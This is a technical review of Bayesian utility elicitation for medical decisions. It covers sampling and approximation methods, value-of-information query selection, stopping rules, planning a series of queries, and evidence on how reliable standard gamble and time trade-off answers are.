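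A Markov chain can look stable while sampling only part of the posterior. If the patient takes x at 0.7 and then the gamble at 0.6, the posterior with a 10% error rate has one peak below 0.6 and another above 0.7. A chain that moves in steps of about 0.02 can stay near one peak for hundreds of steps. Short chains started on opposite sides would give means near 0.48 and 0.79, so one would favour surgery and the other the drug. The true mean is 0.586, which favours surgery. Running several chains from widely separated starting points can reveal this problem, because the results are unreliable if the chains disagree. Longer runs help, as do occasional steps large enough to cross between the peaks. With a single outcome, the simplest remedy is to return to weighting, which has about 8,050 effective draws in this case.

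None of these checks detects coding errors that affect every run equally. Comparing the code's output with a known answer, such as the error-free mean of 0.790, can catch some of them.

### Sampling or a fast approximation

The alternatives to sampling replace the posterior with a simpler distribution by a fixed calculation. Chopin and Ridgway (2015), in *Leave Pima Indians alone*, describe such methods as fast, but with errors that are difficult to assess. The Laplace approximation finds the highest point of the posterior and fits a normal curve with the same curvature there. After one answer of x for sure at p = 0.7 under the probit model with s = 0.1, both this method and moment matching do well:

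| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that surgery is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.747 | 0.105 | 17% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.734 | 0.100 | 20% |
| Matching moments | 0.747 | 0.105 | 18% |

The errors can be much larger with more answers and more unknowns. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* infers a curve from 45 simulated comparisons between 25 points. The exact posterior is strongly skewed, and neither the Laplace approximation nor expectation propagation describes it accurately. In a second example, with both comparisons and numerical measurements, the Laplace approximation puts the mean much too low and expectation propagation makes the distribution too wide. Both match the exact posterior where there are numerical measurements, because it is symmetrical there. Biyik and colleagues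 also found that a distribution fitted to random draws estimated simulated users' preferences better than a Laplace approximation. The fitted distribution was discrete and so could take more varied shapes, which may explain part of the difference.

Speed is the main argument for the approximations. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner (2010) match moments after each answer, using a normal distribution with no correlations between the weights of different attributes. With 20 items, their program took 10.4 seconds to choose a question when it considered every pair, and about 1 second when it considered only pairs that included the current best item. Each pair has three possible answers, so the program simulated 570 and 57 updates respectively, at about 18 milliseconds each. Their best strategy reduced the loss quickly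 even though the simulated users answered according to a different response model. They did not compare their approximation with the exact posterior or with sampling, so its error remains unknown.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, use variational inference, which chooses a family of simple distributions and adjusts its parameters to find the member closest to the posterior. They report that an update takes less than a second, and argue that Markov chain methods are too slow for their purposes because they can need tens of thousands of steps. Their method still uses random draws to estimate how to adjust the parameters. Drawing standard normal values and transforming them, instead of drawing directly from the fitted distribution, reduced the median variance of these adjustments from 7.35 to 0.02 on one data set.

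The accuracy test compares the method with one that treats every answer as free of error, using the same data set for both. The score measures agreement with the true preferences.

| Share of biased answers | Variational inference | Answers treated as error-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.936 | 0.959 |
| 10% | 0.907 | 0.906 |
| 20% | 0.882 | 0.853 |
| 30% | 0.856 | 0.799 |

This supports allowing for mistakes, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the approximation loses. Measuring this loss would require running a sampler on the same response model. Variational inference also measures closeness in the opposite direction from moment matching, with an infinite penalty if the fitted distribution gives any probability to impossible values. It therefore cannot fit a normal distribution to an error-free answer, because every normal gives some probability to values the answer rules out.

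Guo and Sanner asked their simulated users to compare items without gambles, as did Wang and colleagues. Both studies' timings probably carry over to standard gamble queries because the calculations are similar, but their accuracy results may not, since people may make different mistakes when a question involves probabilities.

The size of the problem probably matters more than the type of question. Chopin and Ridgway found that methods even simpler than Gibbs sampling were hard to beat on small data sets, such as one with 8 predictors, but that few methods remained competitive with about 100 predictors. The drug-or-surgery decision has one unknown, and 10,000 weighted draws estimate its expected loss of 0.023 with a standard error of about 0.0005. The system can reuse these draws for every query it considers, since each possible answer only changes the weights. The prenatal decision has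 27 unknowns even after splitting the utility into parts. For that decision, the system could use a fast approximation to compare possible queries, or to provide a starting point for a sampler that checks the final recommendation.

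## Choosing the next query and deciding when to stop

Before asking a query, the system can work out what it would recommend after each possible answer. If the recommendation would be the same either way, the answer can't improve the decision. Chajewska and colleagues choose each query by how much they expect its answer to improve the decision, and stop once the expected loss from the current recommendation is small enough.

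### The value of information

The value of information (VOI) is the expected utility of the best option after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best option now:

VOI(p) = P(sure) × best EU after "sure" + P(gamble) × best EU after "gamble" − best EU now.

In the running decision, the drug has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.8 u(x), surgery has 0.72, and the prior for u(x) has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.15, so surgery is the better option for now. Suppose the system offers p = 0.65 and answers are free of error. With probability 0.3694 the patient takes x for sure, which raises the mean of u(x) to 0.753 and the drug's expected utility to 0.8026. Otherwise the patient takes the gamble, and surgery is still better. Therefore

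VOI(0.65) = 0.3694 × 0.8026 + 0.6306 × 0.72 − 0.72 = 0.0305.

The table gives the same calculation for other offered probabilities. The last column shows how much each query would reduce the variance of u(x) on average.

| p | Probability of "sure" | Drug's EU after "sure" | VOI | Expected fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.841 | 0.715 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.50 | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.0084 | 54% |
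| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.0279 | 64% |
| 0.65 | 0.369 | 0.803 | 0.0305 | 61% |
| 0.70 | 0.252 | 0.832 | 0.0282 | 54% |
| 0.80 | 0.091 | 0.896 | 0.0160 | 32% |

The value is exactly zero below about p = 0.47. Most patients would take x for sure at such a low p, so this answer raises the drug's expected utility only slightly, and surgery remains the better choice.

Queries at 0.50 and 0.70 reduce the variance equally, but the one at 0.70 is worth more than three times as much to the decision. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, note more generally that often only a small part of the information about someone's preferences affects the recommendation. But measures of information are usually easier to compute, and many systems use them. *QUIVER* (2026) describes an optimiser that can either query the user's preferences or evaluate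 another candidate solution. The optimiser values a query by the expected fall in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) and an evaluation by the expected gain in utility, and treats the two as comparable. These are in different units, so the comparison depends on how much utility a unit of information is worth, which varies between decisions.

The expected loss from recommending surgery now is also 0.0305. This is the average, over the prior, of what patients with u(x) above 0.65 would lose by not taking the drug. An error-free answer at 0.65 shows which treatment is better, so it removes the whole loss. No query or series of queries can be worth more than the current expected loss, because even complete knowledge of the patient's utilities would gain only that much.

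### Why the best query lies at a tie

The offered probability p can be any number between 0 and 1, but the system doesn't have to search the whole range. Chajewska and colleagues prove that for each outcome the most valuable p is a utility at which two strategies are equally good. A strategy is a complete plan, such as which prenatal test to have and what to do after each result. In the running decision, two strategies are equally good only at a utility of 0.65.

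The proof starts by holding the utilities of all other outcomes at their means. The expected utility of each strategy is then a straight line in u(x), and two different lines cross at most once. Suppose the system offers p = 0.70. It will recommend the drug if the patient takes x and surgery if the patient takes the gamble. Patients with u(x) between 0.65 and 0.70 take the gamble and have surgery, although the drug would be better for them. Lowering p to 0.65 gives these patients the drug and changes nothing for anyone else, which adds 0.0023 to the value of the query. If the system offers p = 0.50 instead, patients with u(x) between 0.50 and 0.65 take x and get the drug, although surgery would be better for them. Raising p to 0.65 gives them surgery and adds 0.0221.

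The argument works for any starting p and any two strategies. Moving p may make a third strategy best after one of the answers, but switching to it can only increase the value further.

A third strategy may be better than the two tied ones for a patient at the tie. Suppose there is also a gentler operation with probability 0.48 of full recovery, 0.4 of condition x and 0.12 of death. Its expected utility is 0.48 + 0.4 u(x), so it is the best treatment when u(x) is between 0.6 and 0.7. The most valuable query is still at 0.65, where the drug and the original surgery tie at 0.72, even though the gentler operation has an expected utility of 0.74 there. After this query the system would recommend either the drug or the original surgery, so the best p is the one that divides patients correctly between those two. An expected loss of about 0.0025 remains, mostly from patients whose u(x) is near 0.65.

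If k strategies are each best for some value of u(x), the number of pairs that could tie grows with k². But the best query must be at a tie between the strategies recommended after its two answers. As p increases, the mean of u(x) after either answer increases too, and a strategy that stops being best after one answer can't become best again after that answer. This leaves at most 2k − 1 candidates. Chajewska and colleagues also show that k is no larger than the number of nodes in the decision tree, whereas the total number of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

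The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. If they are correlated, the means of the other utilities change with u(x). Under a joint normal distribution, these means change linearly, so the lines stay straight and the result still holds. After the first answer the distribution is no longer normal, so Chajewska and colleagues refit a normal distribution before they compare queries.

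Correlation also gives value to queries about outcomes that play no part in the decision. One such outcome is y, the condition somewhat worse than x, whose utility has mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6 with u(x). Given u(y) = 0.611, the mean of u(x) would be 0.65, so the best query about y is at p = 0.611. This query's value is 0.0130, less than half that of the best query about x, but it could still be the better choice if patients find y much easier to imagine than x.

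Mistaken answers reduce the value of a query and can change the best p. With a fixed error rate of 10%, the value at 0.65 falls from 0.0305 to 0.0204, but 0.65 is still the best p. If errors are more likely near indifference, as in the probit model with s = 0.1, the best p rises to about 0.672. The system gives the patient's momentary impression only partial weight, so an impression of 0.672 corresponds to a mean of 0.65 for the true utility. Asking at 0.672 instead of at the tie (0.65) raises the query's value only from 0.0227 to 0.0230.

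### The full procedure and its stopping rule

Chajewska and colleagues combine these calculations in a loop:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution. Only the mean of each outcome's utility matters for this step.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy. If it is below a threshold fixed in advance, recommend the strategy and stop.
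3. Otherwise, calculate the value of information at the candidate ties for every outcome, and ask the most valuable query.
4. Update the distribution with the answer and return to step 1.

Suppose the threshold is 0.02. The expected loss starts at 0.0305, so the system asks about x at p = 0.65. If it assumes answers are error-free, the expected loss then falls to zero and it stops. If it assumes an error rate of 10%, the expected loss falls to 0.018 if the patient chooses x and 0.005 if the patient chooses the gamble, so it stops either way. With a threshold of 0.01, it would stop after the gamble but ask again after x. If errors are independent, choosing x again would reduce the expected loss to 0.002, while choosing the gamble would cancel the first answer and return the loss to 0.0305.

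Chajewska and colleagues estimate the expected loss from random draws, and note that Chebyshev's inequality limits the number needed. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and M. The variance of a single loss is then at most M²/4, so the average of n independent losses has a variance of at most M²/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality,

P(the estimate is wrong by ε or more) ≤ M² / (4nε²).

To keep this probability below δ, the system needs

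n ≥ M² / (4ε²δ).

For surgery in the running decision, M is 0.28, the loss of a patient whose u(x) is 1. The bound therefore requires 0.28² / (4 × 0.005² × 0.05) = 15,680 draws for an error below 0.005 with 95% confidence. This number is very cautious because the bound allows for the worst possible distribution of losses. The standard deviation of the loss under the prior is about 0.056, so by the normal approximation about 490 draws would be enough.

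A threshold on the loss doesn't account for the burden of each query. Boutilier measures this burden in units of utility and considers a query worthwhile if its value exceeds its burden. The query at 0.65 has a value of 0.0305, so it is worth asking if the burden is 0.02. If the burden is 0.08, the system should recommend surgery immediately, because even a long series of queries couldn't gain more than 0.0305. Chajewska and colleagues suggest a similar extension in which the burden depends on the query. They expect queries close to the indifference point to be harder for people, and a second consecutive query about the same outcome to be easier than one that returns to an earlier outcome.

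### A trial on prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues tested the procedure on 51 utility functions that an earlier study had collected from pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. The decision model had 108 outcomes. They divided the women into five groups and tested the procedure on each group in turn, using a prior estimated from the other four. The prior was a normal distribution without correlations. The chance of a chromosomal abnormality depends on the mother's age, so they ran the tests separately for each age, using all 51 utility functions every time.

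The ranges in the table show how the averages varied with the mother's age.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of queries | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most queries | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss after the last query | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

(The paper also prints standard deviations, but they can't be right. Counts between 2 and 16 with an average of at most 3.9 can't have a standard deviation above 5, and the paper gives 13 or more.)

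Even 9 queries is far fewer than the about 500 that a binary search on every outcome would take. The earlier method of sorting people into groups by their best decisions needed more questions than the new procedure. Its average loss was similar to the new procedure's at the looser threshold and much higher than the new procedure's at the stricter one.

The threshold limits the average loss over the posterior, so a woman with unusual utilities can lose far more. At the looser threshold, one woman lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst and best outcomes. A system that must protect every individual could keep asking until it reaches a guaranteed bound like Wang and Boutilier's, but this would take many more queries. In the trial, the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the procedure tended to stop late rather than early.

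Chajewska and colleagues also measured how far each offered probability was from the woman's indifference probability. The average distance was 0.41 for the first query, 0.21 for the second and 0.13 for the third. They conclude that the queries are easy to answer, which seems right for the first query but less clearly so for the third. Under a probit model with s = 0.1, a person 0.41 away from indifference would almost never err, while someone 0.13 away would err about 10% of the time. Queries about the running decision are harder to answer, because the average distance is already 0.13 on the first one.

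The program took each answer from the women's stored utility functions instead of asking the women themselves, so every answer was consistent with the utilities used to measure the loss. Real patients would make mistakes, and the stored utilities were estimates from interviews in which people often give inconsistent answers. The trial is good evidence that few answers are needed when they are accurate, but it doesn't show how many a clinic would need.

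### When no single answer is enough

The procedure looks only one query ahead. Boutilier constructed a case in which this approach fails completely. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes have utilities between 0.9 and 1 for the user, and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1. All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the pair the user likes. The system can choose one of six risky options, each of which gives either of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, or a safe option that leads to a seventh outcome with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

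At the start, each of the six outcomes has a mean utility of 0.35, so every risky option is worth 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the safe one. Suppose the system offers outcome 1 for sure against a gamble with p = 0.5, and the user takes outcome 1. The liked pair must then be either outcomes 1 and 2 or outcomes 6 and 1. The risky option that leads to outcome 1 or 2 is worth 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.725, which is still below 0.75. If the user takes the gamble, no risky option is worth more than 0.5. Neither answer would change the recommendation, so the query's value of information is zero, as it is for every other query.

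After a favourable answer to the first query, a second query would identify the pair. If the user also likes outcome 2, the pair is 1 and 2, and if not, it is 6 and 1. Either way, the system can then choose an option worth 0.95. But a rule that asks only queries with positive value recommends the safe option without asking anything, which gives up 0.20 in expected utility.

Chajewska and colleagues' stopping rule would at least reveal the problem, because the expected loss is 0.20 and the loop wouldn't stop at any reasonable threshold. But the loop would have no basis for choosing a query, since every query would have a value of zero. A simple repair is to look two queries ahead whenever the expected loss is high and no single query has any value. Two queries are enough in this example. One time in three the first answer is favourable, and the second query then gains 0.20. Otherwise four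 pairs remain, and a query about outcome 2 identifies the liked pair one time in four, for an average gain of 0.05. Planning two queries is therefore worth 0.20 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.10 before costs.

Measures of information avoid this problem, since any answer about the six outcomes reduces uncertainty, but they don't measure how much the answer would improve the decision. An error-free yes-or-no answer provides the most information when both answers are equally likely. A query about the seventh outcome at p = 0.75 therefore provides one bit, while the query about outcome 1 provides only 0.92. A system that maximised information would choose the first query, although a more exact utility for the safe option hardly matters when the user's favourite risky option is worth 0.95.

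### Planning a series of queries

Boutilier treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for acting step by step when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step, the system either asks another query or makes a recommendation. A query carries a penalty but provides evidence about the state, while a recommendation ends the process and yields its expected utility.

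Let P be the system's current distribution and V(P) the value of continuing optimally from there. V(P) is the larger of two quantities:

- the expected utility of the best recommendation under P;
- the highest value, over all queries q, of −cost(q) + γ × [the average of V over the distributions that could follow the answer].

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 1 and a query cost of 0.02, asking at 0.65 in the running decision is worth 0.7505 − 0.02 = 0.7305. This exceeds the 0.72 from recommending surgery immediately, so the system should ask. A discount factor below 1 needs care because it penalizes asking on top of the query cost. With γ = 0.95, which Boutilier uses in one of his experiments, the same query would be worth only 0.713 even with no query cost.

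V appears on both sides of its definition, so the calculation includes the value of later queries. In the ring example, the best plan identifies the liked pair in two queries a third of the time and in three otherwise, an average of 2.67. If each query costs 0.02 and the answers contain no errors, the plan is worth 0.95 − 0.053 = 0.897, against 0.75 for stopping at once. Boutilier's program found plans of this kind. In one run, it asked about outcome 6 first. If the answer was favourable, it asked about outcome 5, and if that answer was also favourable, it recommended the option that gives 5 or 6.

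Solving the problem exactly is impossible in practice because the utilities and the offered probability vary continuously. Boutilier approximates the value of a query about each outcome by a quadratic function of the offered probability and the current bounds on the utilities. The program starts with rough functions and repeatedly corrects them by calculating the right-hand side of the definition for randomly chosen distributions and queries. For a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, 160,000 corrections took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 desktop computer. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each correction took nearly eight times as long. The program does all this before the interview, during which it takes only a few hundredths of a second to choose a query.

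Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless queries, and sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to recommend the best option. He blames the rough formulas, but his treatment of mixtures may also contribute. He calculates the value of a query for a mixture of distributions as the weighted average of its values for the components. This assumes that the system will learn which component is correct without having to ask. In the ring example, the best option for each component alone is obvious and worth 0.95, so the weighted average is 0.93 for every query after subtracting the penalty for asking, even for a query whose answer is already known. The best plan is actually worth only 0.897.

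### Longer plans and larger problems

Later methods plan during the interview instead, starting from the answers the user has given. Wang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Before each question, their program simulates many ways the interview could continue, drawing answers according to their current probabilities. It runs more simulations of questions that have led to good results so far, then asks the question with the best average result. In tests with 6 to 10 alternatives, it left less uncertainty than six other ways of choosing questions, and its advantage generally grew with the number of questions.

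Wang and colleagues' program counts a result as good if it reduces the variance of the user's estimated preferences. This would avoid the problem in the ring example, where the six uncertain outcomes have by far the largest variances. It would be less suitable for the drug-or-surgery decision, because it scores queries at 0.50 and 0.70 equally. Wang and colleagues want to know the user's preferences over all the alternatives, so reducing variance is a reasonable goal. A system that only has to choose one treatment could run the same search but maximise expected utility instead.

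Planning can also help a system decide when to ask. In *Interactively Learning the User’s Utility*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) consider a system that is still learning what its options lead to. It can try its options a fixed number of times and ask the user a fixed number of questions, and at each step it must choose which to do. Their program draws possible worlds from its current beliefs, simulates the remaining steps in each, and scores each simulation by whether it ends with the best option. This method found the best option more often than asking at regular intervals did. In medicine, the equivalent would be choosing whether to learn more about how well a drug works or about how the patient feels about condition x.

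Vendrov and colleagues keep the one-step rule and make it fast enough for very large sets of options. Their method asks users to compare items such as films or books. An exhaustive search for the most valuable pair among 1,682 films would take more than a day. Their program instead starts with imaginary items, which can have any combination of attributes, and improves the comparison by small continuous adjustments. It then replaces the imaginary items with real ones. With a million books, the two fastest versions took about one to three seconds to choose a comparison.

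The last step uses an earlier theorem that resembles the result about ties. Any comparison can be replaced with one between the items that the system would recommend after each answer. If users answer without error, the new comparison is at least as valuable as the original. In both results, the best query asks the person to choose between the recommendations that would follow from the answers. A standard gamble query does this indirectly, by setting p where the two recommendations tie.

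Their film experiment also shows a milder form of the one-step rule's weakness. Exhaustive search for the most valuable comparison reduced the loss fastest over the first two questions, but needed six to bring it down to 0.03. A much cruder method, which draws two possible users at random and compares their favourite films, needed five. A third method, which searches only among the five films with the highest expected utility, did best on the first question but needed nine. The users were simulated, and a difference of one question is small, but the methods that did best at first didn't keep their lead.

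How much a system gains by planning ahead depends on the problem. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that looking one step ahead works nearly as well as full planning when the system has a good model of how preferences are related, because the system can then use each answer to infer preferences it hasn't asked about. It also argues that the gap should widen when the system can ask few questions relative to the number of unknowns, when a few preferences matter far more than the rest, or when the model is weak. Even with a good model, looking one step ahead can fail if the system values a query by how much it immediately improves the decision. In Boutilier's ring, the system knows exactly how the six utilities are related, yet no query is worth asking under the one-step rule. Planning ahead gains nothing in the drug-or-surgery decision, which has one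 unknown, two options and error-free answers, because the first query removes the entire expected loss.

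## How hard the queries are and how reliable the answers

Whether a query is worth asking depends on its error rate and burden, which have so far been assumed. Studies that compare the methods only partly support what health economists often say, that gambles demand more of people than other questions and bring noisier answers. Rating scales usually do better than gambles, but the other alternatives often don't.

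None of those alternatives uses probabilities. On a rating scale, such as the visual analogue scale, the person marks each state of health on a line. In a time trade-off, the person says how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in a given state. A patient who finds 7 years in full health as good as 10 years with condition x gives x a value of 0.7. In a pairwise choice, the person picks the better of two states and gives no number.

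### Completion, time and difficulty

In *Testing the feasibility of eliciting preferences for health states from adolescents*, Crump, Lau and colleagues (2018) used three of these methods in an online survey of 144 American adolescents.

| | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed every question | 100% | 76% | 97% |
| Found the method very easy | 82% | 66% | 76% |
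| Needed help | 17% | 16% | 16% |

The gamble did better than the time trade-off, whose inventor designed it as a simpler substitute. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the time trade-off covered three states and used a slider, while the gamble covered two and lowered p step by step until the respondent switched.

In *The Comparability and Reliability of Five Health-State Valuation Methods*, Krabbe, Essink-Bot and Bonsel (1997) had 104 students in the Netherlands value 13 health states. The standard gamble, the time trade-off and the rating scale each took about 15 minutes, or roughly 70 seconds per state. But instructors projected the states one after another to the whole group in a lecture hall, so the equal times may only reflect the pace of the session.

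A search for indifference takes longer than a single choice mainly because it consists of several choices. In a Japanese study, *Health state utility values for metastatic pancreatic cancer*, a time trade-off took a median of 94 seconds and about five choices, or about 18 seconds per choice. *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states* reports similar times for single choices between two descriptions of a life, which averaged 11 to 18 seconds after the first. The first took 72 to 120 seconds, depending on the version. If gambles take about as long, a yes-or-no query takes a patient well under half a minute once the patient understands the format.

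People can also understand the format and still find the decision hard. In *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, Janssen, Oppe and colleagues (2013) tested a version of the time trade-off on 121 people, and 95% found the task easy to understand. In the pancreatic cancer study, 96% of 220 people found the scenarios easy to imagine, but 79% found it difficult to decide on their answers. Clearer instructions would do little to make deciding easier.

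Pairwise choices can be hard to make too. In *Japanese value set for the Functional Assessment of Cancer Therapy Eight Dimension*, 7% of respondents found it easy to choose between pairs of health states and 67% found it difficult. The states combined several symptoms with a length of survival, and 18% of respondents said they had looked at just a few of these aspects. Krabbe and colleagues also collected 70 pairwise answers from each student, which took 90 minutes. To save time, they left out the 43 pairs where one state was clearly better, so only the difficult pairs remained. The scale they computed from the answers changed drastically when they altered the data slightly, and they discarded it.

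Focus group members in *Valuing child and adolescent health* differed in which kind of question they preferred. Some found pairwise choices simpler and liked that they didn't involve "gambling with someone's life". Others preferred the time trade-off because it let them express more.

### Answers in the wrong order

If one state is at least as good as another in every respect and better in some, nobody should give it a lower value. Krabbe and colleagues counted how often their students gave the better state a lower value. They measured the distance between two states by adding up the differences in severity across five aspects of health, such as pain and mobility.

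| Share of answers in the wrong order | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pairs (distance 1) | 12.5% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| Furthest pairs (distance 8) | 0% | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| All 43 pairs | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.3% |

(Their own summary figures, which give distant pairs more weight, are 2.0%, 4.3% and 4.6%.) The gamble does only slightly worse than the time trade-off, and the rating scale does better than both. Some of the rating scale's advantage may come from the layout, because the students placed the states on shared scales, where they could see the order, but valued them one at a time with the other methods.

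A Korean survey seems to show a larger gap, but its gamble gave people more opportunities to contradict themselves. Ock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of utility weights for major liver diseases according to disease severity*, interviewed 407 people and found that 30.7% gave at least one answer in the wrong order with the gamble, compared with 20.6% with the rating scale. Each person gambled on five diseases, which form ten pairs, and rated only four, which form six.

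The published counts allow a rough correction. The eight diseases fall into three levels of severity, and 19 of the 28 possible pairs involve different levels, so their order is known. A random set of four diseases contains about 4.1 such pairs on average, and a random set of five about 6.8. People made an average of 0.37 errors with the rating scale, or 9% of the 4.1 pairs, and at least 0.88 with the gamble, or at least 13% of the 6.8 pairs. The gamble still does worse, by a margin roughly similar to the one among the Dutch students.

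### Agreement between two interviews

People can give answers that are in a sensible order and still answer differently a few weeks later. In a Lebanese study, *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, 21 people valued eight states by standard gamble twice, three to four weeks apart. The average value changed by less than 0.01, but the intraclass correlation (the share of the variance in answers that persists between interviews) was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.75.

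This figure can be turned into an error for a stated indifference probability. In the running example, true utilities for condition x have a standard deviation σ of 0.15. If t is the standard deviation of the error, then

σ² / (σ² + t²) = 0.667,

which gives t = 0.106, close to the 0.1 assumed earlier. The true error is probably larger. The Lebanese answers covered states from mild to very severe, and those differences count as persistent variance, which makes the answers look more repeatable than they would for one state.

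Comparisons with other methods are mixed. In *Obstetrical outcome valuations by patients, professionals, and laypersons*, respondents answered again after 3 to 16 days, and agreement was substantial for the rating scale but only moderate for the time trade-off. The study didn't include a gamble. In the survey by Crump and colleagues, 103 adolescents came back after a week. Agreement was weak for every method, and the gamble had no visible disadvantage. Kendall's tau-a, on which 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.20 to 0.40 for the rating scale, 0.22 to 0.38 for the time trade-off, and 0.25 to 0.37 for the gamble. Tau-a doesn't count ties as agreement, so it is low when many people give the same answer, even if none of them changes it.

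Krabbe and colleagues report a reliability of 0.77 for the rating scale, 0.65 for the time trade-off and 0.58 for the gamble. These figures measure agreement among the students, not each student's agreement with an earlier answer. Each figure is the share of all variation in the answers that comes from differences between the health states, so genuine differences between people lower it just as mistakes do. A gamble should bring out more differences between people than a rating, because people also differ in their willingness to take risks. The gamble's lower figure is therefore not strong evidence against it, since agreement between people is no reason to prefer a question when the aim is to learn about one particular patient.

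### The search procedure changes the answer

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. In *The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in the order in which they searched for the point of indifference. One moved in small steps (titration) and the other moved back and forth (ping-pong). The volunteers valued two complications of Gaucher's disease, a rare inherited disorder. Titration gave mean utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than ping-pong, and the gap persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks. Differences between the standard gamble and the time trade-off added to this gap, so the utility of the same state could differ by as much as 0.28 depending on the combination of method and search.

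A shift of that size could change the first recommendation in the running example. If the designers had estimated the prior mean of 0.6 for condition x from ping-pong interviews, titration might have given 0.70 to 0.75. That is above the threshold of 0.65, so the system would have started by recommending the drug instead of surgery. Asking more patients would not reveal the problem, nor would asking the same patients again with the same program. The researchers suggest that people may partly create their utilities while answering, in which case there is no single true u(x) for a better search to find.

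The starting point may matter most for people who struggle with the task. Ock and colleagues started every search at a 50:50 gamble. Among respondents who gave answers in the wrong order, the mean utilities of all eight diseases, which ranged from chronic hepatitis to incurable liver cancer, lay between 0.50 and 0.57. The consistent respondents' means ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. Selecting people who gave answers in the wrong order would by itself narrow the range, but means so close to the starting value suggest that many of these people barely moved away from it.

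Asking people for their indifference probability directly, without a search, brings a different bias. In *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview*, Lenert, Sherbourne and Reyna (2001) had 149 patients with symptoms of depression answer one open question asking for this probability and also complete a ping-pong search. The mean was 0.90 for the open question and 0.80 for the search. More than 90% of the patients who answered 1.0 to the open question, which meant refusing any risk, accepted some risk in the search. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.54, although the one to two weeks between the interviews will have lowered it somewhat. This fits Hui and Boutilier's view that people find it very hard to state an indifference probability.

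Presentation can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues (1996) compared the standard gamble and the time trade-off, testing each with both specially designed boards and a printed booklet. With boards, the time trade-off performed better than the gamble. Both booklet versions appeared sensitive to the wording of the questions. *Mapping visual analogue scale health state valuations onto standard gamble* relates ratings to the same four variants and finds larger differences between boards and booklets than between the gamble and the time trade-off.

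A single yes-or-no query at p = 0.65 involves no search, but the number 0.65 could still influence the patient, and none of these studies measured how strongly. Designers can at least estimate the prior from interviews that used the same kind of question as the system will. They can also vary the first offered probability between patients during a pilot and check whether the estimates change with it.

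### Adaptive questioning with real respondents

Chajewska and colleagues' trial took its answers from stored utilities. Economists and marketing researchers have since tested similar adaptive methods on people.

In *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (2024), Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues update a prior after each answer, as Chajewska and colleagues do, but pick the question they expect to be most informative. In simulations, their estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. They then surveyed 2,000 American adults, who made choices for real money. DOSE took less time than the other methods, and its estimates were more accurate and changed less when the researchers measured the same people again. It also showed a stronger relation between risk aversion and cognitive ability, as one would expect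 if noise in the older measures had hidden part of it.

Toubia and colleagues call their version DEEP, for Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences. It describes a person's attitude to risk with three numbers, which represent how they treat probabilities, how they value larger amounts and how much they dislike losses. The researchers worked out every possible sequence of questions beforehand, so the survey software only had to look up the next one. In an online experiment, they compared DEEP with a titration method, testing both on questions they hadn't used for the estimates. For risk, DEEP predicted what people would pay for new gambles significantly better and took about the same time. For choices between earlier and later payments, the two methods predicted equally well and DEEP was faster. Each task took about three minutes.

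These results are good evidence that updating a distribution after every answer works with people who make mistakes. They don't show that it works for the utilities of named outcomes such as condition x. DOSE and DEEP estimate a few parameters that govern all of a person's choices about money, so every answer informs every later prediction. Each new health state adds another unknown utility, and answers about other states inform it only through the correlations in the prior. Respondents also know what $20 is, whereas a newly diagnosed patient has to imagine life with x.

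### Making the gamble easier

The system can offer a probability far from the patient's likely indifference point. The Dutch results suggest that this would reduce mistakes, since the rate of wrong orderings with the gamble fell from 21.6% for the closest states to 1.9% for the furthest. However, those results concern the distance between states, whereas the distance here is between p and u(x).

In the running example, queries that are easier to answer are also less useful. Under the probit model with s = 0.1, which makes mistakes more likely near indifference, about 18% of patients would answer wrongly at p = 0.65 and about 9% at p = 0.80. But the query's value also falls, from 0.0227 at p = 0.65 to 0.0162 at p = 0.80, because at 0.80 most patients take the gamble whichever treatment suits them. The easier query is better only if it lowers the burden by more than 0.0065.

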